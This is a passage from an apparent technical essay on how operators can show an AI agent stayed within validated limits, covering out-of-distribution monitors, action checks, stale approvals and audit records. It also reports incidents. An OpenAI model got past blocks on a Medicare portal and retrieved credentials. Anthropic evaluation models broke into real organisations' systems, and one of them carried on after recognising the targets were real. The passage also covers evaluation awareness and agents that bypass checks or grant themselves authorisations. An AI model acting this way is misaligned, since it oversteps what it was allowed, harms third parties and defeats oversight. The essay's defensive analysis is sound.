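The weakest results matter most for agents. Each monitor in the table missed more than nine in ten conversations in which an assistant lied about a tool or hid its use of one. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation. If an agent reports a payment that never went through, only a few words are out of place, and hundreds of ordinary ones outweigh them in the average.

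They also trained guard models on some of the seven types and tested them on the others. Training on more types clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most types. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard model trained on more kinds of failure will recognise a new kind.

The last row shows the false alarms. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the distance detector flagged 98.4% of them. Perplexity without distance flagged 10.9%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data, its rate fell to 7.6%, and it still caught as many failures as before. They present this as an easy way to remove false alarms.

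For a claim about validated limits, however, most of those alarms were not false. If an operator never tested its system in Swahili, a Swahili conversation is outside the limits, even if it turns out to be harmless. Adding 20 examples to the detector reduces the number of alarms without testing the system. Even if the system passed 20 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. An operator who adjusts a monitor like this should also test the newly accepted cases and record which version of the monitor was running when. Otherwise, the monitor may have raised no alarm only because someone had adjusted it to raise fewer.

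### What a silent monitor proves

When a monitor raises no alarm, the probability that a decision was inside the limits depends on the monitor's error rates and on how likely the decision was to be outside the limits before anyone looked at the monitor. If a monitor catches 95% of outside cases and raises false alarms on 5% of inside ones, the absence of an alarm does not by itself establish with 95% certainty that the decision was inside the limits.

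The prior chance that a decision was outside the system's limits is higher for a decision under review than for an ordinary one. Suppose 4% of an agent's decisions are outside its limits, and those go wrong ten times as often as the rest. There are then 40 failures outside the limits for every 96 inside, so about 29% of failures (40/136) are outside.

Of 1,000 such decisions, 300 are outside and 700 inside. The monitor stays silent on 5% of the 300, which is 15, and on 95% of the 700, which is 665. The chance that a decision was outside, given silence, is:

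15 / (15 + 665) ≈ 2%

If the monitor catches only half of the outside cases, it is silent on 150 of the 300:

150 / (150 + 665) ≈ 18%

The next table repeats the calculation for other catch rates, keeping false alarms at 5% of inside cases. The last two rates are roughly the highest that Li and colleagues' results allow for uncertainty scores, on images and on the easier of the two language datasets.

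| Outside cases caught | Chance that a silent case was outside, for an average decision (4% before) | The same, for a decision that went badly (30% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 40% | 3% | 21% |
| 8% | 4% | 29% |

In the last row, an investigator can infer almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. An alarm doesn't prove that a decision was outside the validated limits either. With the best monitor in the table, the chance that it was outside is 44% after an alarm on an average decision and 89% after an alarm on one that went badly.

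The catch rate is the least reliable of these numbers. If the insurer tried its monitor on 60 outside claims and caught 57, the measured rate is 95%, but the result would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 12%. In that case, the chance that a claim was outside the tested range when the monitor raised no alarm would be about 5% rather than 2%. The 60 claims also represent only the kinds of departure that the testers chose. The German drone's condition monitor might catch nearly every flight above 50 metres and no taped lenses, so a single catch rate for "outside cases" would mean little. An investigator should ask for the rate on the kind of departure that the complaint alleges.

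The calculation also relies on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the monitor detects outside cases that went badly as easily as other outside cases. Those that went badly may be harder to detect, because a claim that looks ordinary can mislead both the agent and the monitor. The second is that the 30% doesn't already take the monitor into account. If the insurer's software sends every flagged claim to a person, then the monitor flagged none of the payments the agent made alone. An estimate of 30% based on the agent's past bad payments would already reflect the absence of a flag. Applying the formula would count that evidence twice, and the right answer would still be 30%.

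Adding a second monitor helps only if it misses different cases from the first. Two monitors that each catch half of the outside cases, and err independently, would together miss a quarter of them. If neither raised an alarm, the 18% would fall to about 11%. But when Feng and colleagues combined five guard models, the outputs were so similar that the group did slightly worse than a single model. An operator should therefore measure how often its monitors miss the same cases before treating several monitors as stronger evidence than one.

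After a loss, an investigator can often do better than rely on the monitor. A monitor has to judge every case within moments and without too many false alarms, but an investigator has weeks to examine one. If the insurer kept the file of the $4,800 claim, the investigator can see that the claimant disputed it and count the disputed claims among the 3,000 tests, even if the monitor raised no alarm.

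## Checking whether the action was permitted

The fourth part of the operator's claim is that every action was inside the validated limits. Operators usually control this with an action check, which tests outside the model whether a proposed action may go ahead. With this check in place, the insurer's agent can't send money itself. It proposes a payment of $4,800 to a certain account, and separate software compares the proposal with the insurer's rules and current facts from the insurer's database. The software then allows the payment, refuses it or passes it to a person.

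*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines the check as a function with three inputs: the proposed call, the agent's identity and limits, and the rules. It returns a decision and a signed log entry. No model takes part, so the same inputs always give the same decision. If the agent's identity has expired or the rules are unavailable, the software refuses the call. Under the design in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the software records every decision, whether or not the action proceeds. The refusals are also evidence that the check was working.

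### Why the check belongs outside the model

An operator can't establish that an action complied with the rules just by asking the model, because whatever led the model to a wrong action can also lead it to a wrong account of that action. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to models that critique their own plans, since the critique comes from the same process as the plan and can have the same blind spots.

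In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had three small language models propose actions on database records, then changed some of the records before the actions took effect. A record's version number goes up when the record changes, so software can compare version numbers to detect a change before it acts. When the check used the version number that the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. When it used the number that the surrounding software had saved, none did. Nearly all the failures came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. For the same reason, the insurer's check should take the policy type from the database, not from the agent's summary.

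### Approvals that go out of date

A check applies to the facts at the time it runs, so the $4,800 approval in the example from Bhadane and colleagues was out of date once the estimate rose to $7,200. Their design handles this in five steps:

1. Estimates, documents, decisions and policy changes enter a log in order, and nobody can alter earlier entries.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules decide on it using only recorded information. The software saves every input to the decision, with its value and version, as the "decision read set". For the claim, this includes the amount, the $5,000 threshold, the agent's authority and the required evidence.
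3. If the rules permit the action, the software issues an "allowance" to carry it out. This is separate from the approval that a person or an agent gave.
4. If a later log entry changes anything in the read set, the allowance lapses for good. Even if the estimate returned to $4,800, the payment would need a new decision.
5. Immediately before payment, the component that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance is still current. No new log entry may come between this recheck and the payment.

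Bhadane and colleagues show that, under four assumptions, this design ensures every irreversible action has a valid decision behind it when it leaves the system. All such actions must pass through the software, every relevant change must reach the log in time, old entries and rule versions must stay unaltered, and nothing may intervene between the recheck and the action. An operator relying on the design has to show that all four held when the system acted. Timely logging may be the hardest for an insurer to meet. If the new estimate is in an unread email, the system still treats the allowance as current and sends the payment.

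The test of the design used 42 hand-written sequences of events, with scripted proposals in place of a live agent. In these sequences, 15 approvals became invalid after being granted. A comparison system that decided once and did not recheck missed all 15. The proposed system identified all 15, held 14 actions before dispatch and compensated for one effect that had already occurred. It required people to review 14 of 43 proposals instead of 5. It also held one of the 15 clean cases because the amount had changed, though the new amount was still within the agent's authority.

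This shows that the software follows its specification, but not how well it would work at a real insurer. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, and they concede that a fresh policy check at dispatch could detect many of the same changes. Two of the four researchers list runctrl.ai email addresses, which suggests a commercial interest in the design.

Other work shows that approvals do become outdated. Across the five simulated environments in *Approved Too Late* (2026), the share of verdicts that had changed after the same delay ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%, so a single expiry time would not suit every system. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories about products that went beyond what someone had approved. In five, an approval remained in effect after a file, a setting or the policy changed.

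Checking whether an approval was cancelled isn't enough to show that it still applies. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports that software which checks only for cancellations passes every cancellation test but fails every test in which the underlying information changes. Such a check would miss the problem with the $4,800 payment, because nobody cancelled the approval when the estimate rose.

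### Which changes should stop an action

If every change stops an action, little work gets done. Zheng and colleagues compared three checks on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. They introduced some changes that made the operation unsafe and others that were harmless.

| What must be true for the action to proceed | Actions blocked after harmless changes | Unsafe actions under the listed conditions | Unlisted hazards caught |
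|---|---|---|---|
| No tracked change anywhere in the system | 100% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| No change to the record concerned | 80% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| The listed conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The check on listed conditions works best as long as the list is complete. Suppose a colleague marks the claimant as a fraud suspect after the insurer's agent has approved the payment, and that mark isn't on the list. That check would let the payment through. A check for any change to the claim file would stop it, but would also stop a payment after someone corrects a phone number. The insurer could reasonably use the stricter check only for large payments.

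Even when the list is complete, two requests checked at the same time can together exceed a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a budget of 10 credits with 9 already spent. Two requests for one credit each arrive together, both are approved because each is checked against the 9 already spent, and spending reaches 11. Two payments of $3,000 could exceed the insurer's $5,000 limit in the same way, so the software has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

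### What the authorisation record should contain

The authorisation record lets someone else repeat the check later. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protected record that ties a permission to the agent, the action, its target and parameters, a period of validity and, where needed, the version of the facts or rules the permission is based on. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes each approval usable only once. The software marks the approval as used before the action starts, so a retry after a crash can't pay the claim again.

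With the read set of Bhadane and colleagues added, the record for the insurer's payment might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claims agent, with a hash of its configuration | Whether the tested system made the proposal |
| Action | Pay $4,800 to a named account, with a hash of the full call | Whether the bank made the same payment |
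| Rules | Payment rules, version 12 | Which rules applied |
| Inputs | Household policy, nothing paid so far, no "disputed" flag, each with its source and time | Whether the inputs were true and lead to the same decision |
| Decision | Allowed, with the time and expiry | Whether the permission was still valid at payment |
| Use | Spent, with the bank's reference | Whether anyone used it twice |

Repeating this check avoids the rounding differences that complicate replaying a language model. The record can also show what information the software lacked. For example, if the claimant had already complained by letter, an investigator would see that nobody had set the flag.

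### Splitting a written rule into parts

Some rules can't be checked just by comparing database fields. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aircraft under a protective medical marking, which may carry only medical cargo. An agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo description to mention ammunition, and orders the crossing. To catch the violation, the software needs the aircraft's location, a record that it received the marking earlier, and a way to interpret the cargo description.

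Their method therefore splits a rule into three parts, which cover place (including where data may travel), time and order, and the meaning of text. A separate monitor checks each part on a copy of the system's state before the action takes effect. The software then combines the results and names the rule behind any refusal. It blocks the action if there is a definite violation. If a violation is only suspected, such as when text matches a list of suspicious words, the software either blocks the action or refers it to a person, depending on the setting.

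They tested nine attacks and nine harmless sequences in each of two simulated military settings, with the same results in both:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 |
| Any one part | 7 of 9 |
| The best pair | 3 of 9 |
| All three, suspected violations sent to a person | 1 of 9 |
| All three, suspected violations blocked | 0 of 9 |

None of these combinations blocked a harmless sequence. With only nine attacks tested, the miss rate could still be as high as 30%, so the researchers generated 400 more cases for each setting. The full system again made no errors, which puts the miss rate below 1.8% for cases of this kind. But the new cases were variations on seven families of attack that the researchers had designed against their own rules. Rewording a text could also defeat a fixed list of suspicious words.

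In 400 simulated evacuations, a planner that didn't know the rules broke them 77% of the time without the monitors and never with them. With the monitors, it delivered the patient's record 85% of the time instead of every time, a drop the researchers attribute entirely to cases where no permitted hospital was reachable. A small language model had more trouble, with the monitors refusing an average of 4.6 of its calls per run in runs without an attack.

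Kekatos and colleagues also looked for ways around their own check and found two serious faults. Some tools could produce a forbidden result without going through the check, and the agent could grant itself an authorisation that a rule required. They routed the missed tools through the check and made the software record who had issued each authorisation. Similarly, if the insurer's agent can edit the claim file, it can remove a "disputed" flag and then pass a check that reads the flag. The record therefore has to show who set each input to the check.

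### Checking a judgement against outside evidence

A plan can obey every rule and still make little sense. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues address this with a "cognition envelope", which checks a model's decision against external evidence before the system may act on that decision. In their example, drones search for a missing person. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a hat, a pipeline built on a language model judges whether the clue is relevant and proposes where to search next.

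A separate program estimates how likely the person is to be in each area, using the last known position, the time since then, walking speeds and terrain. The gate ranks the proposed area against the others and compares its probability with that of the most likely area. If both results are good enough, it accepts the plan. If not, but at least one reaches a lower threshold, it refers the plan to a human. Otherwise it rejects the plan.

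The researchers designed 350 tests from ten search missions, half of them based on real events. For clues within the expected search area, the gate accepted 53% of plans, sent 43% to a person and rejected 5%. For distant clues, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a person and rejected 44%. The gate therefore separates plausible plans from less plausible ones. The tests don't show whether the accepted searches would have found anyone, and the researchers call the results a proof of concept.

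The gate accepted more plans in both groups when the program had already updated its probabilities to reflect the clue. That makes sense for a search, but it makes the check less independent. The program makes this update only if the language model has judged the clue relevant, so a wrong judgement could also make the gate more likely to accept the resulting plan. The model made no such mistake with ten irrelevant clues, but ten tests without an error show only that the error rate is below 26%.

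### When the situation is outside the limits

An action check is also reliable only in situations the rules were meant for. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes this dependence as a chain. The first layer checks a plan against instructions and policy, the second checks that the situation is inside the operational design domain (ODD), and the third controls the action while it happens. Each layer's guarantee assumes that the previous one holds, so leaving the domain voids every later guarantee.

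If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each probability is 0.99, the minimum is 0.97. If the chance of being inside the domain is only 0.70, the minimum falls to 0.68, and even perfect control of the action raises it only to 0.69. These figures are illustrative. The paper, a position paper, treats estimating such probabilities for language-model agents as an open problem, partly because each step of an agent depends on the earlier ones. Changing the model would also require new estimates.

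"Voids" is too strong for the simplest rules. Software can add up payments just as well on a disputed claim, so the insurer could still prove that the total stayed below $5,000. But it could no longer use its tests as evidence that the agent makes good decisions within that limit.

### Coverage and blocked work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how many policy violations an action check prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks. Their software, developed at the company Corners, uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then applies the rules without a model. In simulated customer service for an airline, an agent broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something without the check, and in 2.6% with it. In a retail setting, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

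Those rates cover only the clauses that the researchers encoded for scoring. The software found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the raw rules were also unusable. One required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, which blocked the tools it needed to make the identification. The software catches such faults before the rules go into use.

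In a banking test, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or paid before. The rule blocked every attempted payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked a genuine bill payment because the account number appeared only on the bill. In tasks without an attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

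A check can also help an agent, because after a refusal the agent may correct its mistake. Yu and colleagues found that their airline agent completed tasks more consistently over repeated runs with the check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks on the same benchmark, so operators shouldn't assume this benefit.

Sending every doubtful case to a person can also fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many approval requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting permissions. The record would then show that a person had approved the action, even though nobody had thought about it.

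### The payment and the letter

The $4,800 payment passes under the insurer's original rule because it is for a household claim and below $5,000. If the insurer had also written a rule against paying disputed claims, the check would have held the payment, provided staff had flagged the claim as disputed.

The result of checking the letter to the repairer depends on how the software treats actions that no rule mentions. If it allows them, the log shows that the agent sent the letter, but not that anyone permitted it. If it refuses them, the letter can be sent only if someone wrote a rule that covers it. Refusing by default blocks more useful work, but it gives the insurer better evidence because a rule permitted every action that went ahead.

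A rule can easily limit who receives a letter, but controlling what the letter says is harder. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from the scope of their system. A check of the recipient alone would pass a letter promising that the insurer will pay whatever the repairer charges.

The insurer could also add "the agent may write to repairers" to its rules without running any tests. The check would then pass the letter, and the record would correctly show that the agent had permission to send it. The record can serve as evidence that the agent was within validated limits only if the insurer permits nothing it hasn't tested.

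## Why new kinds of action are hard to place inside or outside the limits

An insurer that permits only what it has tested still has to decide which actions its tests cover. Suppose the agent wrote hundreds of letters to claimants during the 3,000 tests and none to a repairer. Its letter to a repairer about the $4,800 claim was inside the limits if the tests cover "writing letters", but outside them if they cover only "writing to claimants". The insurer also has to choose how to group its test results, but it can set those groups in advance from the claims it expects. It can't do this as reliably for actions, because an agent can take a kind of action that nobody anticipated.

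### What "distribution" means for a large model

The insurer might ask whether such a letter was unusual compared with the model's training data. Because providers often don't disclose the first and largest training corpus, a method that compares inputs with training samples may have no reliable samples to use. Wang and colleagues call a training stage's data unobservable if no sample is available, and partially observable if only summaries or an unrepresentative part are available.

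Full disclosure of the corpus wouldn't settle the question either. Their definition of out-of-distribution leaves open how to measure an input's probability, so somebody has to choose the measure and the threshold. A 200-word letter almost certainly appears nowhere in the corpus word for word, so nearly every letter is new if judged by exact match, though hardly any is new if judged by topic. The field has no agreed measure, and people who choose different ones will reach different verdicts on the same letter.

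The stage also affects what kind of failure to expect. Wang and colleagues describe a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble text in the general corpus but not the later examples of instructions. A model that fails on it has learned the relevant material but doesn't follow the instruction. Similarly, the insurer's agent might have been trained on many messages to tradesmen, but few in which an insurer asks for evidence without accepting liability.

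They also call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or bound in advance how its inputs may change. A method that covers only a set fixed at design time can't cover such a deployment. This is a strong argument against promising that an agent will cope with whatever it meets, but a weaker one against written limits, which only have to be clear about what they include. For example, a rule that the agent may write only to claimants excludes every other recipient, including ones the insurer never imagined.

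A claim about validated limits depends on the operator's own tests, so the undisclosed training data becomes a problem only when the operator wants to apply the results to actions it didn't test. If the insurer tested letters to claimants and argues that letters to repairers will go as well, it is assuming that the model learned to write letters in general, from data the insurer can't inspect. The insurer would do better to test some letters to repairers.

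### More sequences than tests

If an agent has 20 possible actions and takes 50 steps, the number of possible sequences is:

20⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁵

A computer running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Even 10⁶⁵ is too low, because it counts all payments as the same action, regardless of amount or account.

Testing can still be informative when an agent has this many possible sequences of actions. Engineers learn a lot from testing cars, which can also steer and brake in endless sequences. An agent would practically never produce most of its possible sequences, such as 50 payments in a row. The insurer needs to know how much an action depends on what came before it, and how often the agent will do something it didn't do in the tests.

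If each action depended only on the few before it, tests would need to cover only short runs of actions. A 50-step test contains 49 pairs of consecutive actions, 48 runs of three, and so on. This gives the smallest number of tests that could possibly contain every run of a given length:

| Length of run | Possible runs | Fewest 50-step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 9 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 167 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 3,405 |
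| 5 | 3,200,000 | 69,566 |

At best, the insurer's 3,000 tests could cover every sequence of three actions but not every sequence of four. In practice they would cover far fewer, because the agent chooses the actions and repeats the common ones. A language-model agent also usually rereads its history at each step, so a sentence it read at step 3 can change what it does at step 40. The insurer could design the system to reduce this dependence, for instance by starting a fresh session for the payment and passing it only the policy type, the amount, the dates and the "disputed" flag.

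Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how often something new will happen, called the Good–Turing estimate. The insurer writes down each test as a sequence of tool names and counts the sequences that occurred exactly once. If N₁ is that count and n is the number of tests, the chance that the next claim produces a sequence not seen in the tests is about:

N₁ / n

If 150 of the 3,000 tests had a sequence that no other test shared, the estimate is 5%, or 2,500 of the insurer's 50,000 claims a year. The estimate holds only while the mix of claims stays the same, and it measures how often new sequences will appear, not how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely the insurer describes the steps. If the description includes the full text of each letter, nearly every test is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. So the insurer still needs a reason for treating two different letters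 as the same action.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose a storm damages a roof and the bedroom ceiling below it. The owner files separate claims for the roof and the ceiling, and the agent pays $4,800 on each. Both payments are for household claims and under $5,000, but the insurer has paid $9,600 for one loss that it meant a person to handle. The insurer's earlier table of limits caps total payments per claim, but that doesn't prevent this because the two payments have different claim numbers.

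Tuan and Sanyal's definition of compliance wouldn't catch the problem if the agent handled the two claims in separate sessions, because it applies to one trace at a time and each trace complies. To catch it, the software needs a definition of a single loss, such as any damage under the same policy within three days, and has to add up payments across claims. Any such definition will group some claims wrongly. This one would combine a burglary with a burst pipe two days later, and would separate two claims that the owner filed a month apart for the same slow leak.

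The insurer can write this rule because somebody thought of the case, but there will be other combinations that nobody has thought of. In a comment on another of this year's incidents, published by the science-news site Scimex, an expert argues that evaluators have to judge an agent over the whole course of its actions, because no single output or benchmark score shows a danger that develops over several steps. That is right about testing, but evaluators still need to know which results are forbidden before they can recognise one.

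Refusals can help with this. Suppose the agent proposes a single payment of $9,600, the software refuses it, and the agent then makes two payments of $4,800. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent should not quietly search for another route after a request is blocked. The insurer could require a person to approve all further payments to that customer after any refusal. This would stop the two payments even if nobody had defined what counts as a single loss. But it would also send a customer's claims to staff after every mistyped account number, and it would do nothing about the storm damage, where the software refused nothing.

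### How tests differ from use

Agents can work for longer than existing tests last. METR, which measures what AI models can do, publishes models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set of tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. Even if a model completed all five, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave the insurer its 0.1%.

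METR measures ability, not whether an agent stays within limits, but an operator would also have few long tests because they are expensive to write and run. A simple remedy is to make length one of the limits. If none of the insurer's tests ran for more than 50 steps, software can stop the agent at step 50 and pass the claim to a person.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the rate of this "evaluation awareness" rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results overstate how well it behaves in normal use.

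How much this matters depends on how many tests the agent recognises. If the insurer's agent recognised 20.6% of its 3,000 tests and those results are discarded, the remaining 2,382 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.13%, only slightly above the original 0.1%. If it recognised 90%, only 300 tests would count and the bound would be 1%. The true share is hard to know because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The insurer can make recognition less likely by building tests from real claim files.

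Limited use by staff can reveal failures that tests missed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one OpenAI model's failures emerged during a restricted internal rollout. Earlier systems had tended to stop when they met the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software, but this one kept trying to get past them. OpenAI halted access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and later redeployed the model on a restricted basis. The new evaluations are useful, but they test for failures that had already happened.

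### An ordinary research task

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model on research questions about many subjects. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty getting the figures, then took unauthorised actions on a Services Australia portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patient records.

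Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that blocks on the portal were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said its models were "supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics".

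The assumption that the task would limit the method failed. A question about published statistics seems to require only reading them, and a model can answer many such questions that way. The assumption would then look correct in repeated tests, until the model met a question it couldn't answer from public pages. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, which can restrict a model whatever its task.

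OpenAI's review also found activity involving three other agencies, and some of it is hard to classify even in hindsight:

- Its agents queried a reporting system used by the Victorian Department of Health and retrieved survey statistics. OpenAI calls it unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system.
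- From the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents downloaded material that appears to have been public. Separate attempts to get past access controls failed.
- A model used a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales as part of its research, and the system returned operational logs as well as data about the website.

So the operator may be unable to tell whether an action was permitted without asking the owner of the system that received it. Early official accounts were more reassuring than OpenAI's later one. Information Age reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the contacts with the other three agencies as apparently "entirely normal".

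OpenAI's account also changed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. When OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

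This evidence is useful to an operator because an everyday task led to an action its authors hadn't intended, and the company running the model took almost two months to find out. It doesn't show a validated system leaving its limits, because the model was experimental, ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and hadn't been accepted for use.

### A simulation connected to the internet

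On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The model was told in its instructions that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

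The limits in these tests depended on everything the model could reach being fictional. The instructions didn't restrict where the model could look, so when it could reach real companies, the instruction to break in covered them too. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, although the earliest incidents date from April.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

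- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers' calendars showed the year 2026.
- An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

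The usual concern in research on evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better because of it. Mythos 5 instead mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse. An agent trained in realistic simulations could make the same mistake in deployment, so an operator can't assume that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

A model could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic found the six runs among them. A random check of 3,000 would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between the models' goals and what people intend. That seems fair for the runs in which the model believed it was in a simulation, but less so for the four in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued.

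OpenAI has reported a similar problem. It says the UK's AI Security Institute told it in August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber evaluation, in a controlled environment built to resemble real networks.

### When a new action turns out well

An untested action can still be a good one. An experienced claims handler might also have written to the repairer, and an agent that could never do anything new would be much less useful. These are good reasons to extend the limits, but they don't show that the letter was within the limits the insurer had at the time.

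To get the results it needs to extend the limits, the insurer could let the agent draft letters to repairers and have staff approve each one before it goes out. If staff found no serious fault in 300 drafts, the failure rate would probably be below 1%, and the insurer could add such letters to its limits from that day. It could also run the same 300-draft test after a loss, using the configuration the agent had at the time. The results might persuade a court that the letter was a small risk, but they wouldn't show that the insurer knew this when it let the agent write it.

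### Whether an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation

A capable agent might detect when it has reached the limit of its knowledge. Wang and colleagues propose systems that identify how an input is unfamiliar, choose a response, such as looking something up, declining to answer or asking a person, then carry it out and check the result. They argue that this handles cases that adjusting the model alone could not, such as questions about events after its training.

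They concede that such systems fail in new ways. A search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors can compound over several steps. But they argue that these failures are easier to observe than a wrong answer from a bare model, because a person can inspect the document or the tool's output. That helps an investigator if somebody kept the output and looks at it. They also list the first step, telling one kind of unfamiliarity from another, as an unsolved problem.

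The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether newer models are more likely to stop. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest model stopped, though Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. At OpenAI, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a newer model kept going where earlier ones had tended to stop. Recognising the situation wasn't enough to make Opus 4.7 stop.

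An operator who relies on the agent to defer should therefore measure how often it does. The insurer could mix claims from outside the agent's limits into ordinary work, without labelling them as tests, and count how many the agent passes to a person. Even if the agent deferred on all 60 of 60 test claims, it could still miss up to 5% of such claims. The test claims would have to look real, or the agent might defer only because it detected a test. The insurer would also have to repeat the measurement after changing the model or configuration. As with the detectors of unfamiliar inputs, the result would hold only for the kinds of claim the testers had thought of.

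### Limits on effects

Instead of listing permitted methods, an operator can limit what an agent's actions may bring about. This is the best answer to the number of possible sequences, because some limits on effects hold for all of them. Let T be the total the insurer has paid for one loss, starting at zero. Suppose that every payment has to pass through one piece of software, which allows a payment of a dollars only if

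T + a ≤ 5,000

and adds a to T in the same operation. No other action changes T. It follows that T can't exceed $5,000 after any number of steps in any order, so the insurer has a guarantee for all 10⁶⁵ sequences without testing any of them.

The proof holds only if its premises are true. The insurer has to show that no payment can bypass the software, and Kekatos and colleagues found tools that bypassed their own check. The insurer also has to recognise which payments belong to the same loss. Anthropic's test environment relied on a limit on effects too, since nothing a model did was supposed to reach a real system. If the isolation had worked, it would have contained the model's actions whatever the model believed. One measure that Anthropic says could have prevented the incidents is checking every path to the internet before an evaluation. An operator who relies on isolation should keep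 the dated results of such a check.

Some effects are hard to count. A promise in one of the agent's letters may create a debt that payment software doesn't detect until the bill arrives. Other effects happen on someone else's computers, where the operator may never see them.

Limits on effects can also miss what was wrong with an action. In the Medicare case, the intended result was a figure for spending on skin medicines, and Marles called the impact of the incident relatively minor. The main objection was to how the model went about getting the figure. An agent that works on other people's systems therefore also needs some limits on method, such as a list of permitted websites and a rule to stop when a site refuses access. Such a list will sometimes prevent a research agent from finding public information on other sites.

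## Keeping records that others can trust

A limit on which websites an agent may use is easy to check later if there is a complete list of the sites it visited. But the list comes from the operator's own software, and the operator may have to pay if the list shows that the agent broke the rule. An investigator therefore needs some reason other than the operator's honesty to believe the record. The record also has to contain enough detail to check the other four parts of the claim.

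### What to record

For the disputed $4,800 payment, the insurer would need to have kept:

| Item | What to store | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and tests | Hash and date of the written limits and the test report | Whether the insurer had tested the system beforehand |
| System | Hashes of the model and each part of the configuration | Whether the tested system acted |
| Input | All the text that reached the model, in order | Whether the situation was inside the limits |
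| Monitor readings | Score, threshold and version of the monitor | The same |
| Rules | Version of the rules, the facts they used and the verdict | Whether the action was permitted |
| Action | The complete call to the payment tool | The same |
| Effect | The bank's reference and the amount it paid | Whether the bank did what the agent ordered |
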